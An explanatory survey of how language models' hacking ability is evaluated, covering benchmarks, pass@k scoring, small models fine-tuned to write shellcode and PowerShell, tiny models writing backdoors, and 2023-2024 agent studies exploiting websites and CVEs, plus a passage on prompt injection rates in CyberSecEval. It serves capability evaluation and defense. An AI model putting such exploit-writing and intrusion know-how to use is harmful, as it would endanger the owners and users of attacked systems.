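# How the hacking ability of language models is measured, from small early models to those of 2026

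## What is being measured, and what counts as a small or early model

Offensive cybersecurity capability is the ability to attack computer systems by finding flaws in software, writing code that exploits them, and breaking into networks. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have some of this ability because they read and write code and developers now let them run commands on a machine. AI companies, government institutes and academic groups have tried to measure it. Companies use the results to decide who may use a new model and under what restrictions, and defenders use them to judge what attackers might soon do cheaply. The models discussed here range from GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra of September 2026.

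"Hacking" is a loose word for several different skills, and a good deal of confusion about these measurements comes from treating them as one.

### The stages of an attack

An attack on software starts with a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its owner did not intend. The attacker finds one or looks up one that others have published. Suspicious-looking code often turns out to be harmless, so the attacker confirms the flaw by feeding the program an input that triggers it, commonly causing a crash. A crash alone gains the attacker very little. To gain more, such as control of the machine, the attacker needs an exploit, code or input that makes use of the vulnerability. An exploit that works on a live system gives access to one computer. In a company, that computer seldom holds what the attacker came for, so the attacker explores the network, collects passwords and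 moves from machine to machine (lateral movement).

Professionals often divide an attack more finely, using the "cyber kill chain" developed by the arms maker Lockheed Martin. Its seven stages are reconnaissance, weaponization (preparing the attack), delivery, exploitation, installation of software that keeps the way in open, command and control from a distance, and "actions on objectives", such as stealing data. Most of the labor may come in the later stages. *On the Potential of LLMs for Offensive Security*, by Missotten, Rimmer and colleagues, cites a 2016 study by the company SmokeScreen in which attackers spent about 80% of their time on lateral movement, which means spreading from one machine to others in the same network. A single old industry figure is weak evidence, but a test on one machine leaves out lateral movement altogether. Many real intrusions also begin with a stolen password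 or a deceptive email and need no new software flaw.

A model can be good at finding vulnerabilities but poor at exploiting them. In early 2026, Anthropic worked with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and its model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high-severity. Anthropic then gave the model the reported vulnerabilities and asked it to write exploits for them. It produced two in several hundred runs, which cost about $4,000. Both worked only in a test environment from which Anthropic had removed the browser's sandbox, the barrier that limits the damage when one part of the browser fails.

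That gap closed within months. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two newer models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, describes a later Firefox test of 250 attempts, again without the sandbox. Claude Opus 4.8 produced a full exploit in 8.8% of attempts and Mythos 5 in 88.4%. Opus 4.8 often gained control of some of the processor's working memory but failed to complete the exploit.

When Mythos 5 has to find a flaw itself, its success rate also falls steeply between crashing a program and taking it over. Anthropic tested it on about 830 entry points into open-source programs. It caused a memory-related crash or something worse on 80.0% of them, gained some control over what the program writes to memory on 32.4%, and took over the program's execution on 13 (under 2%).

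A model's uneven performance also need not follow the order of the steps in an attack. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges. It succeeded 40% of the time at avoiding detection and attribution, 30% at developing malicious software, 11% at gathering information and 6% at exploiting vulnerabilities. The researchers suspect that it did best at evasion because those tasks depended less on long sequences of perfectly typed commands. Each percentage is based on a handful of tasks, so the ranking is suggestive at best, but one would not expect it if models had a general "hacking level".

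### What goes into a score

Any test of this kind has a task, an environment in which the model attempts it, a scaffold, a token budget, a number of attempts and a grader. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a well-known example, uses 40 tasks from four hacking competitions. They are capture-the-flag tasks, or CTFs, which are puzzles solved by finding a hidden string, the flag. The model gets a written goal, some files, a command line and, where the puzzle involves one, a server to attack. The grader checks whether the model's answer matches the flag. The scaffold is the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. It passes the model's commands to the environment and returns the output until the model gives an answer or uses up its budget. The model and scaffold together are called an agent.

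Even this simple design can be scored in several ways, and the best model depends on the score used. Zhang and colleagues ran the agents unaided, then again with intermediate questions that guided them through each puzzle. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recovered the most flags unaided (17.5%), and GPT-4o recovered the most with guidance (also 17.5%). OpenAI's o1-preview answered the largest share of the intermediate questions (46.8%) but recovered only 10% of the flags, with or without guidance.

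The token budget, the cap on how much text a model may read and write in one attempt, matters even more for recent models. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that about 8% of the institute's tasks were solved only after the cap was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount, so each further gain costs more than the last, though the average run at the 50-million cap still cost only about $10. A later AISI analysis, *More compute, more capability*, gives one recent model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that it completes with a stated probability, here 80%. The same model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to around four hours at 50 million.

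Tight limits on testing seem to explain only part of the poor results of older models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, had only 30 commands per challenge. But when AISI gave older models larger token budgets, they gained less than newer models did. Many earlier agents lost track of what they had done or could not recover from a mistake, so extra tokens mostly led to more errors.

Testers also count attempts differently. Anthropic gives its models one try per task on CyberGym, a collection of 1,507 known vulnerabilities in open-source software. OpenAI counts a simulated network as beaten if any of 16 tries succeeds, a measure called pass@16 (in general, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds). Pass@16 is more relevant to an attacker who can retry unnoticed, and a single try is more relevant when the first mistake will set off an alarm.

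A score also depends on what the grader accepts. CyberGym gives the model a description of a flaw and requires an input that triggers it. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scores 83.8% if it must trigger the described flaw and 99.4% if any crash counts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw, so even a perfect model could not be expected to score 100%.

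Epoch AI's survey of about fifteen tests also found differences in the test environment. ExploitBench, which concerns the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser, leaves the standard defenses on, while ExploitGym, which includes flaws in the same engine, switches them off. A single model name can also refer to versions of different ability. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview existed as an early internal version and a much stronger one that partners received in April 2026. Some people who thought it was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were relying on results from the early version, and their judgment was correct for that version.

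If a puzzle's solution is in a model's training data (contamination), a high score may reflect memory rather than hacking ability. Anthropic worried about this with old Firefox bugs, so it looked for new ones.

A score therefore reflects the whole test setup as well as the model. "Mythos 5 scored 83.8%" is shorthand for the result of a particular version of the model, in one scaffold, with one try at each of 1,507 described flaws, under a rule that gives no credit for crashes other than the intended one. Comparing it with a score from a different setup is risky, especially when the scores are several years apart.

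### Testing with safeguards off

Developers of commercial models train them to refuse dangerous requests, and often add classifiers, which are separate programs that monitor the conversation and block it when it looks harmful. If a model is tested with these safeguards on, its score reflects both whether it can do the task and whether the safeguards allow it, because a refusal scores zero just as a failure does.

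The difference is unusually easy to see with Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because they have the same weights, the numbers set in training that make up the model. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners with the cyber safeguards lifted, and Fable 5 to the public with the safeguards on. ExploitBench divides the path from a flaw to full control into 16 steps, and Mythos 5 completed 10.75 on average. When Anthropic ran Fable 5, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. On most interfaces, a flagged request goes to the weaker Opus 4.8, which averaged 5.56 steps. Anthropic did not publish separate cyber scores for Fable 5 because they would have been nearly the same as those of Opus 4.8.

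Anthropic tests without safeguards because the underlying ability matters most for judging risk, and because the partners actually have access to it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes testing before any safety measures are added, to find the maximum capability; after they are added, to see how much they help; and close to release, to catch late improvements. The first test also shows what a model could do if its safeguards failed. Anthropic says breaking its cyber safeguards is extremely difficult but not impossible. The case for testing without safeguards is stronger for an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run, because no company classifier screens its use and further training can undo its refusals.

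A result with safeguards off is therefore evidence of what the model can do for its developer, a vetted partner, someone who has stolen the weights, or someone who has got around the protections. It is weak evidence of what an ordinary subscriber can do today, because that depends on the developer's policy, which changes. For example, Anthropic lets Fable 5.1, a later public model, do some vulnerability discovery but still blocks riskier work.

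The opposite mistake is to treat willingness as skill. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's testing, GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95% of requests for advanced cybersecurity work and GPT-5.6 Sol to 1.5%. These rates count responses regardless of their quality. Refusals mattered little in the older tests. Zhang and colleagues saw only five on Cybench, all from Claude 3 Opus, so the low scores of 2024 mostly reflect what the agents could not do.

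### Small models and early models

"Small" refers to a model's size, measured in parameters (also called weights), and "early" refers to its date. People confuse the two because most early models were small by today's standards, but size and date support different conclusions.

GPT-2 XL (2019) has 1.5 billion parameters and was the largest of its family. Codex (2021), which OpenAI trained to write code, had 12 billion. GPT-3.5 (2022) was also early, but OpenAI never published its size, so calling it small would be a guess. GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, is small and recent. It has about 20 billion parameters in total but uses only 3.6 billion of them, its active parameters, for each token (a word or piece of a word). The total largely determines how much memory a computer needs to hold the model, and the number of active parameters largely determines how much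 calculation each token takes. GPT-OSS-20b has more parameters than Codex but uses less than a third as many for each token.

GPT-2 XL may fail at a task because it is small, because its 2019 training data was more limited, or because it was never trained to follow instructions or use tools, so its failure is no reason to think a 2025 model of the same size would fail too. Size is also a limited guide to ability among models of similar date. On Cybench, Llama 3.1 405B solved three of the 40 tasks unaided, and Llama 3 70B, with about a sixth as many parameters, solved two. The larger model did better on the intermediate questions, scoring 20.5% to the smaller model's 8.2%.

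Early models are useful for seeing how far the field has come. Small recent ones bear on a more practical matter, what someone can run privately and cheaply, out of reach of a company's safeguards. These are the models that come up most often:

| Model | Developer | Year | Published size (parameters) | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | OpenAI | 2019 | 1.5 billion | yes |
| Codex | OpenAI | 2021 | 12 billion | no |
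| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | 2022 | not published | no |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2023 | not published | no |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 2024 | not published | no |
| GPT-OSS-20b | OpenAI | 2025 | about 20 billion, 3.6 billion active | yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 2026 | not published | no |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 2026 | not published | no |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 2026 | not published | no |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Anthropic | 2026 | not published | no |
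| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 2026 | not published | no |

### What the evidence must answer

For any of these models, the evidence has to show what the model can do at all, how reliably it can do it, and against what kind of target. A single success is enough to show the first. Opus 4.6 produced two browser exploits and failed in hundreds of other runs, which showed that it could write one, but not reliably.

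Of the three, the kind of target is the easiest to overlook. When Mythos Preview took over one of AISI's simulated company networks, AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself. Mythos 5 later completed the same network in six of ten attempts. As of June 2026, no model AISI had tested had completed a similar network with some basic protections, including antivirus software on every machine. Neither test included a security team that would notice the intruder and respond. David Slater, whose company Armadin sells AI-driven attack testing, complained in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) that evaluators were measuring "maybe the most bare bones fundamentals".

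Developers' own danger levels now mention the target. OpenAI puts a model at its highest level, Critical, if it can either develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many "hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given a general goal. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that Astra was the company's first model to reach that level. This is a much larger claim than success on a weakly defended network, though how much larger depends on what "hardened" means. Several companies use such terms in their thresholds, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that there is little agreement on what counts as good security practice.

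## Tests of written attack code, and how small models did on them

Researchers can test part of a model's hacking ability by asking it for a piece of code and checking the result. The model needs no tools and no network to attack, so they could run such tests on models far too weak to work as agents. They took the method from tests of ordinary programming.

### HumanEval and pass@k

Before 2021, researchers mostly graded generated code by comparing its text with a reference solution, either requiring an exact match or scoring the similarity. This marked down correct programs that were written differently. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a test that grades code by running it instead, and OpenAI's Codex, a GPT model further trained on 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub.

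HumanEval has 164 short programming problems. The model is given the first line of a function and a description of what the function should do, and writes the rest. About eight unit tests per problem then run the function on sample inputs and check the outputs. Its creators wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already had solutions to many published problems, and Codex might have been trained on them.

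A model gives different answers to the same problem on different attempts, so the paper reports pass@k. One could measure this by generating exactly k answers per problem and checking whether any of them works, but the result would depend heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues generated 200 answers per problem and calculated pass@k from those. If n is the number of answers and c the number that pass the tests, then for each problem

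pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n are all wrong. The model's score is the average over all problems.

Suppose a model writes 10 answers to a problem and 2 are correct. Its pass@1 score is 1 − 8/10, or 20%. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten answers, and 56 of them contain only wrong answers, so its pass@5 score is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. The paper warns against calculating pass@5 directly from the 20% success rate, as 1 − 0.8⁵, because that estimate is biased and on average too low. In this example it gives only 67%.

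A high pass@k is only useful to someone who can tell which answer works. Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on correct standalone functions, solved 77.5% of the problems when the researchers used unit tests to pick the best of 100 answers, and 44.5% when they picked the answer the model gave the highest average probability. Someone writing attack code can often test it on a private copy of the target, and the higher figure is then more relevant.

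GPT-3 solved none of the problems. GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters, solved between 11% and 12% on a single attempt. The 12-billion-parameter Codex solved 28.8% on a single attempt and just over 70% with 100 attempts. A Codex with 300 million parameters solved 13.2% on a single attempt, slightly more than GPT-J, which was twenty times larger. The likely reason is that Codex had specialized in code, while code from GitHub made up only about 8% of GPT-J's training data. Even a very small model can do well on a narrow task if it is trained mainly on that task, and several later results with attack code fit this pattern.

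These problems were easy, though. Chen and colleagues compared some of them to simple interview questions, and expected a strong student finishing an introductory course to solve more of them than Codex did.

### OpenAI's judgment of Codex as an attack tool

The same paper has an appendix on security, which is one of the earliest assessments by a developer of how its own model might help attackers. It concludes that Codex did not "differentially enable" offensive capabilities, meaning that attackers could already do everything it helped with at least as well using conventional tools.

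Codex was poor at writing complete malicious programs. It struggled to write inputs that trick a database or command line into running an attacker's instructions, although it could write components of malware, such as a routine that encrypts every file in a folder. It was worse at finding vulnerabilities than even rudimentary static analysis tools, which scan code for known bad patterns without running it, and the researchers found no case in which it was better or more efficient than these tools. It had no advantage over ordinary language models at writing deceptive emails. The researchers also consulted professional threat analysts and watched online forums, where people were enthusiastic about automating programming tasks, but they saw no mention of using language models to develop malware.

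They allowed one possible exception, polymorphic malware, which changes its own code so that antivirus software does not recognize it. A model that writes the same program differently each time might help with this, and they thought a more capable model could make it a real problem.

The judgment was probably right for Codex, given how weak the model was at ordinary programming. But the researchers don't report in the appendix how many malicious programs they requested or what share worked, so nobody can run the same test on a later model and compare the results. They measured more exactly whether Codex writes insecure code by accident. In about 30,000 samples, Codex models often chose clearly insecure settings for encryption, with no robust improvement as the models grew.

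### Small models that translate English into attack code

Between 2021 and 2024, Pietro Liguori, Roberto Natella and colleagues at the University of Naples Federico II tested attack code more systematically, with much smaller models. They treated the problem as translation, with a model converting a person's English description of an operation into code. They took models of the kind built to translate between human languages and fine-tuned them, which means training them further on a specialized set of examples. One model, CodeT5+, had 220 million parameters, less than a fiftieth the size of Codex. The researchers chose models they could train themselves partly because public services such as ChatGPT restrict malicious uses, and partly because attackers and defenders both prefer not to reveal their techniques to an outside company.

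Much of this work concerned shellcode, the small program that an exploit causes a vulnerable application to run. Programmers usually write it in assembly language, a readable form of the processor's instructions. The group's first public collection had 3,200 pairs of English descriptions and assembly code, taken from published exploits. Improta, Liguori and colleagues enlarged it to 5,900 pairs in *Enhancing Robustness of AI Offensive Code Generators via Data Augmentation* (2023). A description averages about nine words and the code about six tokens, so a typical item is a single instruction, though about a quarter of the items have several lines.

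Improta and colleagues trained three models on most of this collection and tested them on 590 held-out descriptions. Three people with expertise in assembly language and security checked every answer by hand. The researchers then repeated the test with reworded descriptions. In one version they replaced about a tenth of the words with similar ones. In the other they left out all the verbs, all the names (of registers, for example, the processor's small storage slots), or all the words for structures, such as "register" itself. The table shows the share of correct answers:

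| Model | Original wording | Words replaced | Words left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq (no earlier training on code) | 65% | 51% | 33% |
| CodeBERT | 69% | 49% | 32% |
| CodeT5+ | 69% | 42% | 37% |

Replacing a few words in the requests with synonyms reduced the number of correct answers from CodeT5+ by more than a third. A score of 69% therefore measures how well the models handle requests phrased like those in the training data, and someone who phrases requests differently should expect a lower score.

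The two kinds of rewording seem to have caused different problems. When Improta and colleagues added reworded descriptions to the training data, CodeT5+ recovered almost completely on descriptions with replaced words, reaching 67%, but no model got above 48% on descriptions with words left out. Some of those requests may have been impossible to answer, because even an expert can only guess which register to use if the description omits it. The researchers kept only rewordings that a program scored as close enough in meaning to the original, but 31 people with a background in security had little or no confidence in about 15% of the sample they rated.

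The surrounding lines often contain the missing detail. In *Enhancing AI-based Generation of Software Exploits with Contextual Information* (2024), Liguori, Improta and colleagues gave six translation models the previous line's description along with the current one, which significantly improved their accuracy. Adding a second earlier description helped little more, and irrelevant context did no noticeable harm. The models still relied on a person who had worked out the whole program and described it line by line.

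### Why similar text is a poor measure

Checking answers by hand took Improta and colleagues about 100 hours. Writing unit tests for thousands of fragments would also take a lot of work, so most research of this kind relied on automatic scores of text similarity. The best known, BLEU, was designed for translation between human languages. It counts how many short runs of words in the model's output also appear in a reference answer. BLEU-4, the usual version, counts runs of up to four words.

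*Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* (Liguori, Improta and colleagues, 2022) compared 23 automatic measures with human judgment, using two models and collections of 3,715 assembly and 15,540 Python examples. Human reviewers found 53% of the assembly answers and 59% of the Python answers correct. Scores from the automatic measures ranged from 17% to 87% on the same assembly answers and from 5% to 91% on the Python ones, so the choice of measure could make the same models look much worse or much better than the human reviewers judged them to be.

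A measure based on the number of single-character changes between an answer and the reference can score wrong code above correct code. In one example, a model was supposed to write a test for whether a number is odd but wrote the opposite test. Its line differed from the reference by one character, and the measure scored it 0.94 out of 1. In another, the model's code compared two pieces of text correctly but in a different way from the reference, and it scored 0.47.

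BLEU-4 has another problem with attack code because the fragments are so short. The assembly fragments in this collection averaged under five tokens, so many contain at most one or two runs of four. On individual assembly answers, BLEU-4's correlation with human judgment was only 0.22, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Its average score of 57% was close to the human figure of 53%, but it often gave credit to the wrong answers. Checking for an exact match with the reference worked much better on assembly, with a correlation of about 0.8, because there are fewer ways to write one machine instruction. On Python, no measure had a correlation above 0.57.

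Checking that the code compiles doesn't help much, because it shows only that the code follows the language's grammar. In the same study, 72% of the incorrect assembly answers and 79% of the incorrect Python answers were grammatically valid. Chen and colleagues had found a similar weakness in BLEU on HumanEval, where the scores of correct and incorrect solutions overlapped heavily.

The Naples group later ran attack code and compared the two approaches directly. *The Power of Words* (Liguori, Marescalco and colleagues, 2024) tested models on PowerShell, a Windows command language popular with attackers because it can do a lot without installing a new program. The group collected 1,127 commands with English descriptions and fine-tuned three models: CodeT5+, CodeGPT and CodeGen. Before fine-tuning, the models were close to useless at writing PowerShell and tended to write Python instead. Afterwards,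 none scored above 22% on BLEU-4, which seems poor.

The researchers then ran each generated command and its reference command on a virtual Windows machine, recorded their effects on files, network connections and system settings, and compared the records. Between 92% and 97% of the events that the generated commands caused also appeared in the reference records, and the generated commands reproduced 81% to 85% of the reference events. The score combining both figures was about 88% for all three models. ChatGPT 3.5, with no fine-tuning, scored 83%, even though its BLEU-4 score was only 7.5%. The small specialized models therefore scored two to three times as high as ChatGPT on text similarity, but only about five points higher on what the commands did.

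Even this comparison does not show how many attacks would have worked. A command could reproduce most of the expected events but miss the most important one. The researchers had also turned off the Windows firewall and antivirus software and installed the hacking tools that many of the commands call. They drew the training and test commands at random from the same few sources, so the fine-tuned models were trained on material very similar to the test.

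### Meta's CyberSecEval

By 2024, general-purpose models could write code without fine-tuning, and Meta published a series of security tests for them called CyberSecEval. The second release, *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt and colleagues, 2024), added tests of exploiting vulnerabilities, which Meta ran on its own Llama and Code Llama models and on OpenAI's GPT models. These tests come closer to hacking than translating a single instruction does, because the model has to work out what input will make a flawed program misbehave. But the problems are very small. A later review, *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), describes them as four classes of tests on "toy-scale exploit synthesis". Success on such a test suggests that a model understands a type of flaw, but it is weak evidence that the model could exploit the same type of flaw in a large program, where reaching the flaw may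 take most of the effort.

Results from CyberSecEval need some care, because much of the suite measures something other than skill. The review gives as the headline finding of the second release that between 26% and 41% of prompt injection attempts succeeded. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in a model's input so that it disobeys its developer or user, so this figure shows how easily someone can attack the models and says nothing about how well they attack other software. Another part of the suite has 500 requests to misuse a tool for running code and records how often the model complies. That measures willingness. (The next release, CyberSecEval 3, included a trial with people.)

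### Models with 20 million to 1.5 billion parameters

In 2026, researchers returned to very small models, using better tests. In *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models*, Hortea, Romano and colleagues (2026) asked whether malware could one day carry its own language model and write code on a victim's machine without contacting a server. They tested seven open-weight models with about 20 million to 1.5 billion parameters, without fine-tuning them. The largest is about the size of GPT-2 XL.

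The study has two tasks, both set after an attacker has broken in. In the first, the model writes a program that lists the files in a folder and its subfolders. In the second, it writes a backdoor, a program that lets someone return to the machine over a network. The models wrote both programs in Python, which is very common in training data, and in Lua, which is much rarer. The researchers checked that each program had valid syntax and the required parts, then ran it against unit tests in an isolated environment. They generated ten programs per request and calculated pass@k with the formula from the Codex paper.

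The four models with fewer than 300 million parameters failed everything. The table gives pass@5 for the other three. The first three columns of results show the baseline setup, and the last shows the best result for the largest model among twelve setups:

| Task and language | SmolLM2, 360 million | Qwen2.5-Coder, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 billion (best setup) |
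|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing files, Python | 54% | 81% | 72% | 100% |
| Listing files, Lua | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Backdoor, Python | 0% | 19% | 5% | 100% |
| Backdoor, Lua | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99% |

In the baseline setup, the three models did not differ significantly at listing files in Python, and none could reliably write a backdoor. In the best setups, only the largest model did both tasks reliably. The half-billion-parameter model never scored above 30% on any task except listing files in Python.

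The last column shows only that a model of this size can write these programs under favorable conditions. It doesn't give a typical success rate, because the researchers had to try all twelve setups to find the best one. Like the translation models of 2023, the largest model was very sensitive to how the task was posed. On the Lua backdoor, its results ranged from 0% to 99% depending on the setup, and changes that helped it often made the smaller models worse.

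Hortea and colleagues see a sharp improvement at the top of their size range and suggest that offensive capability is "emerging earlier than previously anticipated". But they tested only one model above half a billion parameters, so the evidence for a threshold at a particular size is slight. Both tasks are close to ordinary programming. Listing files is a common exercise for beginners, and a basic backdoor resembles other programs that accept network connections. So the study mostly shows that small models have become better at programming. The researchers conclude that such models are not yet reliable enough to replace hand-written malware and need too much computing power to be widely used in malware. They did not test whether the programs would escape detection.

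### From a fragment to an attack

All of these tests ask for a short piece of code that a person has already specified. Good results show that a model can save a programmer some work, and that someone who knows what code to ask for might need less skill to write it. They do not show how the model would manage a longer job. Chen and colleagues tested this with Codex, using artificial problems built from simple steps such as converting text to lowercase. Each added step cut the success rate by a factor of two to three. At that rate, four more steps would cut it by a factor of at least 16, even though Codex could often do each step alone. The translation models' success rate fell less with length, from about 71% on single-line fragments to about 56% on longer ones.

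In these tests, the person who wrote the request has already decided for the model which machine to attack, which flaw to use and what the code should do there. Hortea and colleagues assume that the break-in has already happened.

Most of the tests also end with the first answer, whereas an attacker whose code fails can look at what happened and try something else. Hortea and colleagues tested a limited form of this by returning error messages to the models for up to ten rounds. The largest model repaired many of its programs, but the smaller ones gained little. The models were still working from a fixed description and were told what had gone wrong. On a real network, an attacker may get no useful error message and may have to abandon the plan.

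## First experiments with models acting as hackers, 2023 to 2024

In 2023, researchers began to test models as agents, which could see the result of each command before choosing the next. The strongest model in these experiments was GPT-4, so the scores don't show what models can do in 2026. But the experiments are the source of some of the most repeated claims about AI hacking, and several compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and open-weight models on the same attacks.

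### From assistant to agent

Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report how they did it. *PentestGPT* (2023), by Deng and colleagues, describes a tool that uses a language model to guide them. The model proposed each command, and a person ran it, sometimes corrected it, and passed back the result. The researchers tested the tool on deliberately vulnerable practice machines from the sites HackTheBox and VulnHub, and divided the work into 182 sub-tasks. According to a review in *LLMs as Hackers* (Happe, Kaplan and Cito, 2023), GPT-4 broke into six of ten machines and GPT-3.5 into two, both easy.

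The tool also attempted ten of HackTheBox's current challenge machines. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) reports that it completed four of them for $131.50 in OpenAI fees, or about $33 per success. That placed it in the top 1% of the site's 670,000 members, though many members of a practice site are presumably learners. The results also depend on the person working with the model, since someone who can tell which suggestions make sense can correct mistakes that would have stopped the model on its own.

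Andreas Happe and Jürgen Cito, of TU Wien in Vienna, built agents that hacked without a person's help. Their first, which ran on GPT-3.5 in 2023, occasionally took over a single vulnerable Linux machine. With Aaron Kaplan they then built a more careful test of privilege escalation, in which someone with an ordinary account on a machine tries to gain administrator access. The test has 12 virtual machines, each with exactly one setup mistake, such as a password left in a readable file. In the basic version, the agent could run up to 60 commands per machine to gain administrator access.

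In the 2025 version of the study, GPT-4-Turbo took over between 33% and 83% of the machines, depending on the setup, and GPT-3.5-Turbo took over between 16% and 50%. Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters took over between 0% and 33%. One conventional automated tool took over two machines and another took over one.

In tests by Happe and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo took control of 33% of the machines without hints, or 66% when it kept a running summary of what it had learned. A professional with seven years' experience, who had about five minutes per machine, took control of 75% without hints. With hints about what kind of weakness to look for, the model reached 83% and the professional 91%. Happe and colleagues call the model's performance comparable to that of human testers, which is a little generous, because the model scored lower both with and without hints and the human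 figure comes from one person.

### Fifteen test websites

A group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign attracted far more attention in 2024 with two papers. The first, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024), tested agents on 15 vulnerabilities in working websites set up in an isolated environment. The researchers rated four vulnerabilities as easy, six as medium and five as hard. Most belonged to well-known classes, such as SQL injection, in which a visitor enters text that the site's database runs as commands.

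The agent was an 85-line program with a web browser, a command line, a Python interpreter and six public documents about web hacking. Nobody told it which vulnerability to look for. Each task had a defined goal, such as stealing a user's private information, and the agent had five tries of ten minutes each.

GPT-4 succeeded at least once in five tries on 11 of the 15 tasks (73.3%), and in 42.7% of all tries. On three of those 11 tasks it succeeded only once, so with slightly worse luck the 73.3% figure would have been noticeably lower. GPT-3.5 succeeded on one task, a SQL injection. Eight open-weight models, the largest Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, succeeded on none.

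GPT-4 also needed a lot of support. When the researchers removed both the documents and the detailed instructions, its score fell to 13%, close to GPT-3.5's.

They then tested the best agent on about 50 live websites, which they picked partly because the sites looked old and poorly maintained. It found one vulnerability, on a site that held no personal information. This is a much lower rate than 11 out of 15, but nobody knows how many of the 50 sites had a vulnerability to find.

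### Fifteen disclosed vulnerabilities

Two months later, the group moved from test websites to real software. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) covers 15 vulnerabilities that were already public but that some users had not yet patched. Fourteen came from the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and one came from an academic paper. Most were in software for websites. The researchers chose open-source programs and left out any vulnerability that they could not reproduce. Eleven of the vulnerabilities dated from after the end of GPT-4's training data, which reduces the risk that the model had seen them in training.

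This agent was 91 lines of code. It could use a browser, a command line, a code interpreter, file-editing tools and web search results, and it had the CVE description of the vulnerability. It again had five tries, and the researchers judged by hand whether each had worked.

GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 vulnerabilities (the 87% reported in headlines) in at least one of five tries, and succeeded in 40% of individual tries. It exploited nine of the 11 newer vulnerabilities. GPT-3.5 and the same eight open-weight models exploited none. Two widely used security tools, ZAP and Metasploit, also exploited none, but the researchers could not run them on several of the vulnerabilities, so that comparison favors GPT-4. Fang and colleagues estimated that each successful exploit cost $8.80, compared with $25 for half an hour of an expert's time.

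When the researchers removed the description, GPT-4 identified the right vulnerability in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of those five, an overall success rate of 7%. They concluded that finding a vulnerability is harder than exploiting it.

### Rohlf's criticism

Security researcher Chris Rohlf had already objected to the website study. In *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* (Rohlf, 2024), he pointed out that conventional tools had long been able to find and exploit the same kinds of flaws by trial and error. The study had not compared GPT-4 with any of these tools.

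*No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), his response to the second paper, is more damaging. Rohlf found public exploits for 11 of the vulnerabilities. Most were a few lines long, and the official US vulnerability database linked to them. Since the agent could search the web, GPT-4 may have found and run working exploits instead of devising its own. When Rohlf gave GPT-4 only the CVE description for one vulnerability, it failed because the description lacked a detail that the public exploits supplied.

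He also objected that 15 vulnerabilities are a tiny share of the thousands added to the catalogue every year, and that choosing ones that are easy to reproduce may have made the results misleading. The researchers had withheld their prompts, code and the model's output, so nobody else could check what the agent had done. Shanchieh Yang, of the Rochester Institute of Technology, told Gregory (2024) that the 87% might be an overstatement and also asked for the code. The researchers said OpenAI had asked them not to publish the prompts, and they offered to share them on request.

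Daniel Kang, one of the Illinois researchers, gave some evidence for Rohlf's account a few days before Rohlf's post. He told The Register that the agents could follow links in CVE descriptions for more information. They evidently could have found exploits that way, though this doesn't show how often they did.

The fall from 87% to 7% also fits his account, because without the description the agent did not know which exploit to search for. If exploiting were the easy part, GPT-4 should have exploited most of the five vulnerabilities it identified without the description. The experiment cannot separate GPT-4's own skill at writing exploits from its access to exploits written by other people.

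The closest thing to a reply is a later experiment by the same group, reported in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2026). They tested agents on 14 web vulnerabilities, all newer than GPT-4's training data, without describing the vulnerabilities to the agents, and made sure the agents did not search for them online. A zero-day is normally a vulnerability unknown even to the software's maker, but these were already in the CVE catalogue and were new only to the agents. A team of GPT-4 agents, in which one planned and others specialized in particular types of attack, exploited 42% of the vulnerabilities within five tries and succeeded in 18% of individual tries. A single GPT-4 agent, also given no descriptions, exploited about half as many within five tries.

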